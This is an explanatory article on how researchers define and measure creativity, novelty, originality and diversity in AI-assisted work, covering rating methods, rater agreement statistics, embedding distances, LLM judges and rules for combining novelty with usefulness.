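# How creativity, novelty, originality and diversity are measured in AI-assisted work

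## What do creativity, novelty, originality and diversity mean?

Creativity research is a branch of psychology that studies how people come up with new and worthwhile things. Since the 1950s, psychologists in this field have built tests and rating scales to score creativity. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, researchers in psychology, management and computer science began to apply these measures, and many new ones, to work that people make with generative AI. Their papers report effects on "creativity", "novelty", "originality" or "diversity". Authors often use these words interchangeably, but they mean different things, and the same set of works can score high on one and low on another.

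To see the difference, suppose ten people each list a few uses for a brick, as in the Alternate Uses Task, a common test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object. Eight write "doorstop". One writes "grind it up and scour knives with the dust", another writes "boil it for soup", and nobody else gives either answer.

Originality is how uncommon an answer is among the answers to the same task. The knife and soup answers are equally original, since one person in ten gave each. Novelty is how far an answer departs from earlier or expected work. The knife answer is not very novel, because nineteenth-century households routinely cleaned their knives with brick dust. Creativity, in the usual definition, also requires that the idea serve some purpose, which rules out the soup. Diversity is how much the answers differ from one another, so it is a property of the whole set rather than of any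 single answer. If the eight people who said "doorstop" had given eight different answers instead, the set would have become more diverse without any change to the knife answer.

### The standard definition of creativity

Most psychological definitions of creativity have two parts. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger gave this "standard definition" its best-known wording in 2012: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." Abraham (2023), in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*, credits the earliest version to the psychologist Morris Stein, who wrote in 1953 of a novel work that people accept as "tenable or useful or satisfying". Authors also use "novel", "unique", "new" or "unusual" in place of "original", and "useful", "valuable", "fitting" or "appropriate" in place of "effective".

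The second half of the definition is meant to exclude nonsense. Frank Barron, another early researcher, warned in 1955 that a rare response may come from ignorance, randomness or delusion, as Abraham recounts. His warning applies to automatic scoring such as the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible and scores the distance between them without checking whether the words serve any purpose. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) tested two deliberately non-creative baselines on the DAT, and both scored higher than state-of-the-art language models.

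Some authors add a third condition. The philosopher Margaret Boden requires that a creative idea be surprising as well as new and valuable. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, adapts three similar conditions from patent law, which requires an invention to be new, useful and non-obvious. He multiplies the three, so a zero on any one gives zero creativity. The psychologist Robert Weisberg would instead drop the value condition, arguing that judgements of value change over time and judgements of creativity would change with them.

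Many papers on creativity don't use the standard two-part definition. Plucker, Beghetto and Dow (2004), in *Why Isn't Creativity More Important to Educational Psychologists?*, examined 90 journal articles from 1996 to 2002 with "creativity" in the title. Only 38% defined the term explicitly; 41% implied a definition and 21% gave none. Two articles used the word more than a hundred times without defining it. Of the 34 explicit definitions, only 17 included usefulness, one of the two parts of the standard definition.

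### New to whom, and useful for what?

The standard definition also leaves open what originality and effectiveness are relative to. Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, points out that something is original only relative to a context, meaning some group or history, and effective only relative to a norm, meaning some goal or standard. In one of his examples, Betty, a New Caledonian crow, built a tool to reach food, having never made such a tool or seen another crow make one. Her tool was new within her own experience and worked for her own purpose. In another, people who call Vincent van Gogh creative are comparing his paintings with the history of art and judging them by the norms of critics and historians. Both examples satisfy the definition, but a finding about one kind of creativity may not hold for the other.

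Boden's terms for this difference are widely used. An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (historically creative) if nobody in history has had it before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the example of Newton's discovery of calculus, which counts as creative even if Leibniz got there first, because it was new to Newton. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, since an idea that is new to the world must be new to its author. But an idea can be P-creative without being H-creative, as the knife answer is if the person who wrote it had never heard of the old practice.

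*Creative Priming* (2026) argues that as language models absorb more of what humanity has written, the gap between what is new to the model and what is new to the world shrinks. The argument is reasonable for a model working alone, but it does not carry over to a person working with one. A chatbot's suggestion may be entirely new to that person even though the chatbot has already offered it to thousands of others.

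Philosophers disagree about whether a creative thing must be useful, and they test the question with cases such as an ingenious instrument of torture. Paisley Livingston argues that a creative product need only be effective for its intended end, whether or not that end is good. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird go further and argue that a creative thing need not be good in any way. In laboratory research, *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues, 2025) splits usefulness into feasibility, which is whether anyone could practically carry out the idea, and value, which is mostly how well the idea would achieve a goal. For example, a brick house for a hamster is feasible but has little value to people who don't have a hamster.

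Runco and Jaeger noted that their definition does not settle who decides whether something is creative. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi held the social view that Van Gogh's creativity came into being only when enough art experts saw something important in the paintings, after his death. Abraham, by contrast, objects that researchers have outsiders rate an answer, then draw conclusions about the mind that produced it, and never ask the person whether the idea felt new or satisfying to them. Stein had already made this point in 1953 with the example of a child who fixes the bell on a tricycle. The child may go through much the same stages as an inventor, but the product is just a working bell. The objection is particularly relevant to AI-assisted work because ratings of a finished story are evidence about the story, but weak evidence of how much creative thinking its human author did.

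### Novelty and originality, nested in opposite ways

In the brick case, novelty meant a comparison with history, and originality meant a comparison with the other nine people. Many authors distinguish the two terms differently or do not distinguish them.

*Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats novelty and originality as synonyms. *Identifying Quality, Novel, and Creative Ideas* (Dean, Hender and colleagues, 2006), whose rating scales are popular in brainstorming research, makes originality one component of novelty. J. P. Guilford and his collaborators, who pioneered creativity tests in the 1950s, instead made novelty a component of originality, which they assessed through uncommonness (which other authors call novelty), remoteness and cleverness.

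Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist behind the patent-law definition, argues in his slides *Defining Creativity* (2021) that "novelty" conflates two properties. He calls an idea original if it was unlikely to come to mind, and surprising if the person did not know beforehand that it would work. A chemist who tries an unlikely compound, knowing from theory that it will work, has an original idea but not a surprising one. In 2012, Simonton still used "novelty" for the criterion he paired with surprise. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner uses "original" in another sense, for an idea that its author did not copy, even if many other people have had it.

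| Source | How novelty and originality relate | What else the larger term contains |
|---|---|---|
| Ismayilzada and colleagues | They are the same thing | – |
| Dean and colleagues | Originality is part of novelty | How far an idea changes the accepted way of seeing the problem |
| Guilford's group | Novelty, as uncommonness, is part of originality | Remoteness and cleverness |
| Simonton, *Defining Creativity* | "Novelty" mixes originality with something else | Surprise |
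| Kronfeldner | They are separate: "original" means not copied | – |

None of these definitions is wrong, since a definition is a convention, but a rise in "originality" means something different in each row. On Guilford's scheme, for example, the score could go up because people gave cleverer answers, even if those answers were no rarer than before.

*How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) measures how far generated molecules differ from known data, calls this novelty, and describes it as an "originality check". It then combines novelty with uniqueness and diversity into one score for "divergent creativity". Although a single molecule can differ from known ones, diversity is a property of a batch, so the combined score can't be used to judge individual molecules.

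### Three choices behind every measure

These words are used loosely, so it is safer to identify a measure by how it works than by its name. What it captures depends largely on three choices: what is measured, what it is compared with, and who or what does the judging.

A measure may apply to one work, one person's answers, or everyone's works together. Bianchi and colleagues illustrate the second level with uses for a brick. Someone who suggests a paperweight, a step and pavement chalk has moved between categories of use, while someone who suggests a paperweight, a bookend and a doorstop has repeated one idea, holding things in place. Psychologists call moving between categories flexibility and score it separately from fluency, the number of ideas. Neither score measures whether people's answers resemble one another, since ten people could all give the same flexible list. Researchers who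 worry that AI makes everyone's work alike are concerned with the third level, and they call a fall in diversity across people homogenisation.

Measuring diversity at one level can give the wrong idea about diversity at another. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compared five base language models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. The further training raised the average DAT score from 77.4 to 81.4, so the words within a typical list were further apart in meaning. But the lists became more alike, as the average number of distinct words a model used over 40 responses fell from 296 to 97.

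The reference set is the collection of works against which a researcher judges whether a work is new or rare. It can be the other answers from the same session, a sample collected years earlier, a model's training data, or all of the author's earlier work. Suppose all ten people in the brick case had consulted a chatbot and written down the knife answer. Everyone in the group would then have the same answer, but it may still be rare in an older sample of a hundred people who worked without help. A researcher who used that sample would report high originality for all ten, while one who compared the ten with each other would report low originality. Both results would be correct, so readers can't interpret an originality score unless the paper also states the reference set.

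The judge can be a panel of people, a formula, or a large language model asked to rate the work (an LLM judge). The choice can decide the result. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) collected ratings of 100 short stories written by people and 100 written by language models, without revealing to any human or LLM rater where a story came from. Human readers gave the two groups nearly the same average for originality, 3.13 for the human stories and 3.18 for the AI ones, a difference well within chance. The LLM judge gave the human stories an average of 4.68 and every AI story a perfect 5. A researcher using only the human ratings could report that the AI stories were no more original than the human ones, while a researcher using only the LLM judge could report that they were clearly more original.

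### From a quality to a number

Psychologists have terms for describing how a number can fail to measure what it should. The quality a study is meant to measure, such as originality, is called the construct. The procedure that turns it into a number, such as counting how many of ten people gave the same answer, is called the operationalisation.

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, as when two raters independently score the brick answers and rank them in much the same order. Reliability is necessary but easy to achieve. Counting the letters in each answer would be perfectly reliable, but it wouldn't measure originality.

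Validity is harder to achieve, and two kinds matter here. Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree. Tutone and colleagues tested the Creativity Index for it. The index is an automatic score that rises as fewer of a text's word sequences appear in existing writing. Its correlation with human ratings of creativity was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, and its correlation with ratings of ten related qualities was never above 0.11. The index clearly failed the test, at least for short stories and ordinary readers.

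Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of two supposedly different constructs do not give the same result. If raters score the brick answers for novelty and usefulness, and every answer gets nearly the same mark on both, the raters are probably recording one general impression. Whether people can rate creativity, novelty and originality separately has to be tested by comparing their scores, because giving them three scales does not show that they can.

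Much automatic scoring depends on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image so that similar items lie close together; the embedding of "doorstop" should be near that of "bookend". To compare two embeddings, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The calculation multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both:

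cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose "doorstop" is (4, 3), "bookend" is (3, 4) and "soup" is (−3, 4), each of length 5. Doorstop and bookend have a similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. Doorstop and soup have a similarity of (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. Researchers commonly subtract the similarity from 1 to get a distance, which is 0.04 for bookend and 1 for soup. Soup is the much more distant idea by this measure, even though it is useless, because the calculation doesn't account for usefulness.

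The same distance between embeddings can be used to measure novelty, surprise or diversity. Ismayilzada and colleagues describe its use for novelty, as the distance between a text and other texts, and for surprise, as the average distance between consecutive passages of one story. The average distance between all pairs of works in a set measures diversity. These measures differ in what they assess and what they compare it with, so a reader who knows only that a study "used embeddings" cannot tell which of them it used.

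### The jingle and jangle fallacies

All this leads to two errors that psychologists already have names for. The jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. The jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley added in 1927, is assuming that two things are different because they have different names.

Studies use the word "creativity" for different things, a problem known as the jingle fallacy. Dean and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of creativity and idea generation and found that some researchers called an idea creative if it was novel, while others also required it to be applicable, effective and implementable. Two studies with these different definitions can reach opposite conclusions about the same brainstorming tool without contradicting each other. The names of metrics cause the same problem. *Rethinking Creativity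 Evaluation* (2025) concludes that the Creativity Index mainly reflects lexical diversity (variety in word choice) and has little to do with whether the ideas are original. A story with an unoriginal plot could therefore score well if its wording were unusual.

Jangle, the use of different names for the same thing, is harder to spot because nothing looks wrong. Bianchi and colleagues note that researchers traditionally assess originality by having experts rate answers on a scale from "not at all creative" to "very creative". One paper could report these ratings as originality and another as creativity. They also note that raters usually score only originality, because usefulness is difficult to score. A review that treated the two papers as separate evidence, one that AI raises originality and the other that it raises creativity, would count the same kind of evidence twice and have no evidence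 about usefulness.

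## How do people rate creativity, and can they tell it from novelty and originality?

Whether a study reports creativity, novelty or originality, its scores often come from people who rate the works. The three main procedures differ in what researchers tell the raters about the meaning of "creative". Experts usually get no definition, trained raters get a written guide, and lay raters get a labelled scale or several scales that the researcher averages. If raters can't tell creativity, novelty and originality apart, all three procedures will produce much the same scores under different names.

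### Experts without a definition

The psychologist Teresa Amabile published the Consensual Assessment Technique in 1982 to get around the dispute over definitions. In her definition, a product is "creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative", and appropriate observers are people who know the product's field. Jeffries (2012) explains in *Amabile’s Consensual Assessment Technique* that the judges' agreement is enough, even if they don't know why a work is creative.

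Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, reviewed how researchers use the technique. The standard procedure runs as follows:

1. The researcher collects works that different people made for the same or a similar task.
2. Several judges with experience in the field look at the works, each in a different random order.
3. Working alone, with no training and no definition, each judge rates how creative the works are compared with one another. An art student's drawing competes with the other students' drawings and not with Picasso's.
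4. If nobody has used the task before, the judges also rate qualities such as technical execution and aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher can check whether the creativity marks merely repeat them.
5. The researcher calculates how far the judges agree and, if they agree well enough, averages their marks.

In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues gave 205 students about ten minutes to write a haiku-like poem on a science fiction theme. Ten published poets then read all the poems twice, first sorting them into low, medium and high, then giving each a mark from 1 to 6. The poets were asked to put roughly the same number of poems at each of the six levels, and were not asked to give reasons.

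When judges mark on a curve like this, an experiment on AI has to put the AI-assisted and unassisted poems in the same pile. A judge who spreads marks evenly from 1 to 6 gives any pile an average of about 3.5, however good the poems are. If one panel marked the AI-assisted poems and another marked the unassisted ones, the two averages would therefore be almost the same, even if one set were much better. Even with a mixed pile, the scores can't be compared with those from another study.

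Cseh and Jeffries found studies that used from 2 to 134 judges and scales of 3 to 10 points. In one data set, each judge appears to have made 3,564 ratings, so it is unlikely that any judge compared every work with every other.

### Trained raters with a written guide

Researchers often train assistants to rate answers to the Alternate Uses Task and give them a guide, because there are no experts in finding uses for an object such as a brick. Paul Silvia and colleagues wrote a widely used guide in 2008, based on the three facets of originality from Guilford's group: uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness. Forthmann, Bürkner and colleagues quote its definitions in *A New Perspective on the Multidimensionality of Divergent Thinking Tasks* (2019). A common answer is one that many people give. A remote answer is far from everyday uses and obvious responses. Clever answers strike people as "insightful,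 ironic, humorous, fitting, or smart". Under the guide, a random or inappropriate answer may be uncommon but is not creative.

Raters consider all of this and give one mark from 1 to 5. The mark covers more than rarity, since "fitting" and the rule against inappropriate answers bring in some usefulness. It also doesn't show why the rater chose it. One rater might give grinding up a brick to scour knives a 4 because few people think of it, while another might give it a 4 because it is ingenious.

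To save time, some researchers have raters give a single mark to a person's whole list of ideas. Forthmann and colleagues had two raters do this for 249 people, who each listed uses for eight objects, and then tested whether the scale measured the same ability at every step. A model with a single ability fitted the marks well for objects where the instructions asked for creative ideas, but a model with a different ability at each step fitted better where they asked for as many ideas as possible. Under the latter instructions, a person's ability to score above the lowest mark was only loosely related to their ability to reach the upper marks. The same scale can therefore measure somewhat different things depending on what participants are trying to do.

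### Lay raters and averaged scales

*On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* (Hass, Rivera and Silvia, 2018) tested whether untrained people could replace trained assistants, who are not always available. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated 2,091 ideas from 80 people. The ideas were either uses for a brick or a knife, or consequences of an imaginary event, such as people no longer needing sleep. The workers rated the uses from 1, a "very obvious/ordinary use", to 5, a "very imaginative/re-contextualized use".

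Hass and colleagues kept the word "creativity" off the scale because people have their own ideas of what it means, although they did tell the workers that the scale measured creativity. They also used "obvious" instead of "common". Many people suggest making art out of bricks, so a rater who has just seen the idea twenty times may call it common, even though it departs further from a brick's usual purpose than building a wall does. Using "obvious" moved the scale away from originality, meaning rarity among the answers, and closer to novelty.

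Other researchers ask lay raters for several scores and average them. In *Judging Popular Novels as Creative Products*, Form, Aue and Kaernbach (2019) used a questionnaire of this kind, the Creative Product Semantic Scale, whose two main dimensions are novelty and resolution (roughly, usefulness). Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser used a shorter version in their experiment on AI-assisted short stories, averaging scores for how novel, original and rare a story was into one novelty index. Averaging cancels some of the random error in each score. It also assumes that the three words mean the same thing, so a story that a reader finds original but not rare gets a middling score.

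### How researchers calculate agreement

The usual measure of agreement is Cronbach's alpha, which test designers originally used to check whether the questions in a test hang together. Here each rater takes the place of a question. In its simplest form,

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between two of them. Researchers commonly treat 0.70 as the minimum.

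Alpha rises with the number of raters, so a large panel can have a high alpha even if any two of its raters hardly agree. Kaufman and colleagues also had 106 students rate the poems. The students' alpha was 0.935 and the poets' was 0.832, but the poets agreed with one another more. These alphas imply an average correlation of about 0.12 between two students and about 0.33 between two poets. Kaufman and colleagues calculated that a panel of ten students would have had an alpha of only 0.575.

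Alpha also ignores how strict each rater is. If one judge always gives two points more than another, the two are perfectly consistent but never agree on a mark. Some versions of another statistic, the intraclass correlation, count such differences as error and some do not, and Cseh and Jeffries note that many researchers fail to distinguish them. The study by Hass and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. With three raters and two objects, genuine differences between the people who wrote the uses had a variance of 0.167. Error that disturbs their ranking had a variance of 0.088. Adding the raters' strictness and the difficulty of the objects raised the error to 0.187. The two coefficients are then

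consistency = 0.167 / (0.167 + 0.088) = 0.65

absolute agreement = 0.167 / (0.167 + 0.187) = 0.47

The first figure applies when the same raters score everyone, and the second when different raters score different groups. In the second case, a strict rater's low scores for one group could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

### What agreement leaves open

Neither statistic shows what the raters agreed about, which could be polish or humour. If ten readers rated stories for creativity but all responded mainly to smooth prose, their alpha would be high, and a chatbot that smoothed every sentence would appear to make writers more creative.

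Amabile's extra ratings in step 4 are meant to catch this. In her work with children's collages, she used factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together. Creativity and technical goodness formed two fairly independent groups, so those judges were not just rewarding neat cutting and gluing. Many later studies lack this check because, as Cseh and Jeffries found, some researchers collect only a creativity rating.

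A large German dataset shows that raters can agree closely on creativity scores even when it is unclear what the scores mean. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies from five research groups, with 49,391 answers from 2,320 people on uses for 15 objects. In every study, at least two trained raters scored each answer for creativity. Agreement within the studies, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.786 to 0.902, which is conventionally considered good.

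However, the rater guides defined a creative answer differently. The definition generally combined novelty (unusual, original, unique or surprising) with effectiveness, which could mean appropriate, useful, clever, interesting, exciting or humorous. In the guide by Silvia and colleagues, cleverness and humour are signs of originality. A funny but impractical use for a brick could therefore gain marks for effectiveness in one laboratory and for originality in another. The agreement figures can't show this difference, because they compare raters who used the same guide. Saretzki and colleagues also call the marks creativity ratings in their methods, but treat them as measures of originality in their discussion.

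### Does a creativity rating follow novelty or usefulness?

A more direct test is to collect separate ratings of the same ideas for novelty, usefulness and creativity, and see how well the first two predict the third. In *Are Creative Ideas Novel and Useful?*, Diedrich, Benedek and colleagues (2015) had 18 judges rate around 5,000 ideas this way, which 1,500 people had produced in a verbal task and a drawing task. Novelty predicted the creativity ratings far better than usefulness did.

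Novelty and usefulness also interacted, with usefulness affecting creativity ratings only among highly novel ideas. Being practical did little to raise the rating of an obvious use for a brick, but it did raise the rating of a surprising one. Diedrich and colleagues conclude that novelty is a first-order criterion of creativity and usefulness a second-order one.

Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Evaluating Creativity*, asked whether this depends on the kind of idea. They recruited 121 people and kept 112 after removing those who failed attention checks or answered at random. Each person rated 48 unusual uses for a table or a shoe and ten real proposals for reviving cities in economic decline. The raters judged each idea's novelty (how "novel, unusual, or unexpected" it was) and usefulness (how "useful, effective, or practical" it was). They judged creativity last, not knowing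 until then that they would have to, and the researchers deliberately left the term undefined.

The researchers then fitted a separate regression for each rater, predicting creativity marks with one weight for novelty and one for usefulness. A novelty weight of 0.48, for example, means that among ideas with the same usefulness mark, a novelty mark one standard deviation higher goes with a creativity mark that is on average 0.48 standard deviations higher.

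| Study and ideas | Weight of novelty | Weight of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Diedrich and colleagues, verbal and drawing tasks | 0.75 to 0.81 | 0.26 to 0.32 |
| Lloyd-Cox and colleagues, uses for a table or shoe | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Lloyd-Cox and colleagues, urban proposals | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Usefulness had little weight in the creativity ratings of the table and the shoe. It had three times as much weight for the urban proposals, though still less than novelty. Raters in the 2022 study may have cared just as much about novelty despite the lower weights, because one person's marks contain more random error than a panel's, and this error pulls the weights towards zero.

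Raters also varied widely. For the everyday objects, the weight they gave to usefulness had a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so a sizeable minority judged more useful ideas to be, if anything, less creative. Personality explains a little of this variation. Raters who scored higher on openness tended to give more weight to novelty for the everyday objects and to usefulness for the urban proposals, but the correlations were small (0.23 and 0.20).

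In one earlier study that Lloyd-Cox and colleagues review, 776 people rated unusual uses and real products, and novelty again mattered more than usefulness. The study covered only 12 ideas and could not show whether the type of idea made a difference. Another study, of scientific ideas, relied on raters' descriptions of how they judged and found novelty and usefulness equally important.

A "creativity" rating from the Alternate Uses Task is mostly a rating of perceived novelty, so we can infer little about whether ideas are useful from a claim that AI raises creativity on this task. Ratings of practical proposals are closer to the standard definition of creativity. These experiments do not show whether people can separate novelty from originality, because Lloyd-Cox and colleagues used "novel" and "unusual" in the same question.

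### Scales that describe each level

Dean and colleagues reviewed 90 studies and found that the studies defined creativity in different ways. To make the constructs easier to separate, they proposed a scale with four dimensions: novelty, workability (whether anyone could put the idea into practice), relevance (whether it addresses the problem and would help solve it) and specificity (whether it is worked out in detail). Each dimension has two sub-dimensions.

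Dean and colleagues wrote a description for each level of each sub-dimension, and raters pick the description that fits the idea rather than a number between "not at all" and "very". They then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether ratings group together as the researchers predicted. The two sub-dimensions of each dimension were closely correlated, and the four dimensions were clearly distinct. Agreement between raters stayed high when other people used the scales, when the problems changed, and when the ideas came from groups working with software instead of by hand.

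This is good evidence that raters can tell novelty from workability and relevance, the parts of usefulness. It doesn't show that they can tell novelty from originality, because originality was one of the two ratings that made up novelty. The analysis succeeded partly because those two ratings were correlated. The scales also didn't include an overall creativity rating to compare with the others.

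### Telling the facets of originality apart

Telling uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness apart is a harder test, because all three are parts of originality. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, compared people and language models on this test, using students' solutions to engineering and social problems, such as helping people with learning impairments remember information. At least three raters with engineering training had already rated each solution for originality, and those ratings served as the benchmark.

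Seventy-two people with a degree in science or engineering each rated 15 solutions for originality from 1 to 5 and explained each rating in a sentence or two. They then rated uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness separately, with definitions available. About half of them first saw three example solutions with originality scores of 1, 3 and 5. Two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, did the same task with similar instructions.

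Among the human raters, correlations between pairs of the four ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.67. Remoteness correlated less with originality and uncommonness when raters saw examples. Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that raters without examples have to search their memory for similar solutions, which draws their attention to how far the new one is from the familiar ones. They suggest that raters with examples can spend that effort on other aspects.

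The models predicted the benchmark better than people did. Their originality marks correlated with it at 0.60 and 0.67 without examples and at 0.74 and 0.76 with them, compared with 0.44 and 0.47 for people. But the models hardly distinguished the facets. With examples, some of the correlations between a facet and originality reached 0.99. Although the prompt included the statement that "even common solutions can score high if presented cleverly", the models' marks for cleverness and uncommonness rose and fell together. A researcher who asked such a model for four scores would therefore get nearly the same information from each. Newer models may distinguish the facets better, but high accuracy on originality doesn't guarantee that they will.

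### Two readings of the evidence

People may form a single impression of an idea and use it to rate every quality the researcher asks about. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a good overall impression, or one striking quality, raises the ratings for everything else. Ratings of urban proposals in the study by Lloyd-Cox and colleagues are consistent with this. Raters who gave the proposals higher ratings for novelty on average also gave them higher ratings for usefulness, with a correlation of 0.49. But some of those raters may just have been generous, and the correlation for everyday objects was −0.09, so the effect is not universal.

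On the other reading, people can separate the constructs if the scale gives them something concrete to look for. The scales by Dean and colleagues are the best evidence for this. *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* (op 't Hof, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides some more, from a design without such detailed scales. In that study, 60 students and 60 runs of AI models rated 16 short stories, half by people and half by AI, for creativity, originality and appropriateness. The students rated the human stories as more original but no different in appropriateness. The AI raters gave the AI stories higher ratings for appropriateness but no different ratings for originality. A single general impression could not produce this pattern, because it would move both ratings in the same direction. With only 16 stories, though, a few unusual ones could have strongly influenced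 the results.

The correlations from Laverghetta and colleagues fit either reading. They take the human figures of 0.45 to 0.67 as a sign that raters partly distinguished the facets. But random error also lowers correlations. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If each rating had a reliability of 0.7, correcting for noise would raise an observed correlation of 0.67 to 0.67 / 0.7 = 0.96, leaving almost no distinction between the facets. An observed 0.45 would rise to 0.64, which still leaves a clear distinction. A halo effect, by contrast, makes the observed correlations too high. Without the reliability of each person's facet ratings, it is hard to tell how much of the gap between people and models comes from better judgement and how much from noisier ratings. The change in the human pattern after the examples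 is stronger evidence of judgement, since noise alone would not affect remoteness in particular.

The second reading is right about novelty and usefulness. People can rate them separately, and the results differ in sensible ways from one kind of idea to another. Whether people can separate creativity from novelty depends on the task, and on the Alternate Uses Task the two ratings are hard to distinguish. The studies provide almost no evidence that people separate novelty from originality. A reader who rates a story on scales labeled only "novel" and "original" has no reason to compare it with earlier literature for the first and with the other participants' stories for the second, and usually can't see those other stories. If a researcher wants the two ratings to differ, the instructions have to say what to compare the story with for each.

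### Experts, lay people and authors as raters

The choice of rater can matter as much as the choice of scale. In the poetry study, the poets' and students' average marks correlated at 0.216, so they shared less than 5% of their variance. Replacing the poets with students would have produced a different ranking of the poems. The poets were also harsher, with a mean of 3.09 compared with the students' 4.47. The students' mean may be unreliable, though, because the published table lists their highest average as 6.88 on a scale that ends at 6.

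Experts and less experienced raters sometimes agree more closely than that. Amabile had artists, art teachers and psychologists rate the creativity of girls' collages. The artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with the art teachers' and at 0.44 with the psychologists'. Cseh and Jeffries cite a study in which film critics and novices ranked films very similarly, even though the critics gave lower marks. In other work, people with intermediate experience could replace experts as judges of writing, but not of engineering designs.

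Lay raters can agree closely with trained raters on simple tasks. In the study by Hass and colleagues, online workers' average ratings correlated with those of trained raters at 0.80 for uses of a brick and 0.82 for uses of a knife. But the correlation was −0.10 for the consequences of people no longer needing sleep, so agreement on one prompt does not guarantee agreement on another.

Examples may help bring lay judges closer to experts. In Dollinger and Shafran's (2005) *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research*, five artists rated 200 students' drawings without guidance. Five psychologists rated the same drawings after seeing 16 drawings from an earlier study that showed the range of work. A statistical analysis found a single dimension behind both groups' creativity ratings. Showing examples makes psychologists a cheaper substitute for artists, but it gives up Amabile's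 principle that judges should use only their own standards.

Kaufman and colleagues see some value in lay ratings. They compare them with film awards that the public votes for, from which a studio can learn what audiences enjoy, although these awards often go to different films than the Academy Awards. By the same logic, ordinary readers' ratings of AI-assisted stories show what those readers find creative. Lay readers might find a plot novel when experts in the genre would recognise it.

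*Idea evaluation* (Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford, 2007) describes a common tendency to underestimate the originality of truly novel ideas. If AI assistance led to fewer very original ideas and more fairly original ones, raters with this bias would tend to underestimate the loss.

Authors' ratings of their own work differ from other people's. Kaufman and colleagues cite research on artworks suggesting that experts may be harsher than the artists or their peers, though it used only one to three experts. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues treat evaluating one's own ideas as a related but distinct process and leave it out of their study. Authors can report whether an idea was new to them (P-creativity), which an outside rater can't observe. But they rarely know how many other people had the same idea, so a self-rating is poor evidence of originality.

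### Knowing that AI was involved

Raters' beliefs about who made a product also affect their ratings. Summarising earlier experiments, op ‘t Hof and colleagues report that people generally rate a product as less creative when told that an AI made it than when told that a person did, though there are exceptions. The likely reason is that people think an AI puts in less effort.

When a study is meant to measure the product, giving the same story a lower mark because of its label is a bias. Tutone and colleagues avoided it by not telling their raters where the stories came from. The effect is less clearly a mistake under other definitions of creativity. A rater who thinks creativity lies partly in the process learns something relevant from the label and may lower the mark for that reason.

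A study that discloses the use of AI will therefore probably get lower creativity ratings than one that hides it, even with the same stories, raters and scale. If the source is hidden, readers may still guess it from the style, and this could affect their ratings. The experiments in the summary concern works that people believed an AI had created, so the penalty could be smaller or absent when a person writes a story around one suggestion from a chatbot.

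## How are novelty and usefulness combined into one creativity score?

Suppose judges rate two ideas on scales from 1 to 5. Idea A gets 5 for novelty and 2 for usefulness, while idea B gets 3 and 4. The standard definition of creativity requires both qualities but has no rule for combining them, so it doesn't settle which idea is more creative. Researchers use several rules, which differ in how far a high rating for one quality can make up for a low rating for the other. In this table, N is novelty and U is usefulness.

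| Rule | Formula | A | B | How the qualities trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall rating, if judges weight novelty three to one | 0.75N + 0.25U | 4.25 | 3.25 | One point of novelty makes up for three of usefulness |
| Average | (N + U) / 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | One point makes up for one point |
| Product | N × U | 10 | 12 | An extra point is worth more on the weaker quality |
| Harmonic mean | 2NU / (N + U) | 2.86 | 3.43 | The same, but more strongly |
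| Minimum usefulness of 3 | N if U ≥ 3, otherwise reject | Rejected | 3 | Nothing makes up for low usefulness |
| Factor score | w₁N + w₂U | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Correlations in the data set the rate |

### Overall ratings and averages

When judges give a single overall mark, they combine novelty and usefulness in their heads. The first formula only approximates this, based on the finding by Diedrich and colleagues that novelty counts roughly three times as much as usefulness. Judges with those weights would clearly prefer A. But the weights vary from judge to judge, and the mark alone doesn't show whether an idea scored well because it was new or because it was useful.

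Averaging novelty and usefulness makes their weights explicit. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), which proposes a method for getting creative solutions from language models, scores creativity as the mean of utility and novelty. A language model rates utility, and novelty depends on the solution's distance from the most similar known concept. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, however. If novelty scores ran from 0.2 to 0.9 and all utility scores fell between 0.7 and 0.8, novelty would decide almost the whole ranking.

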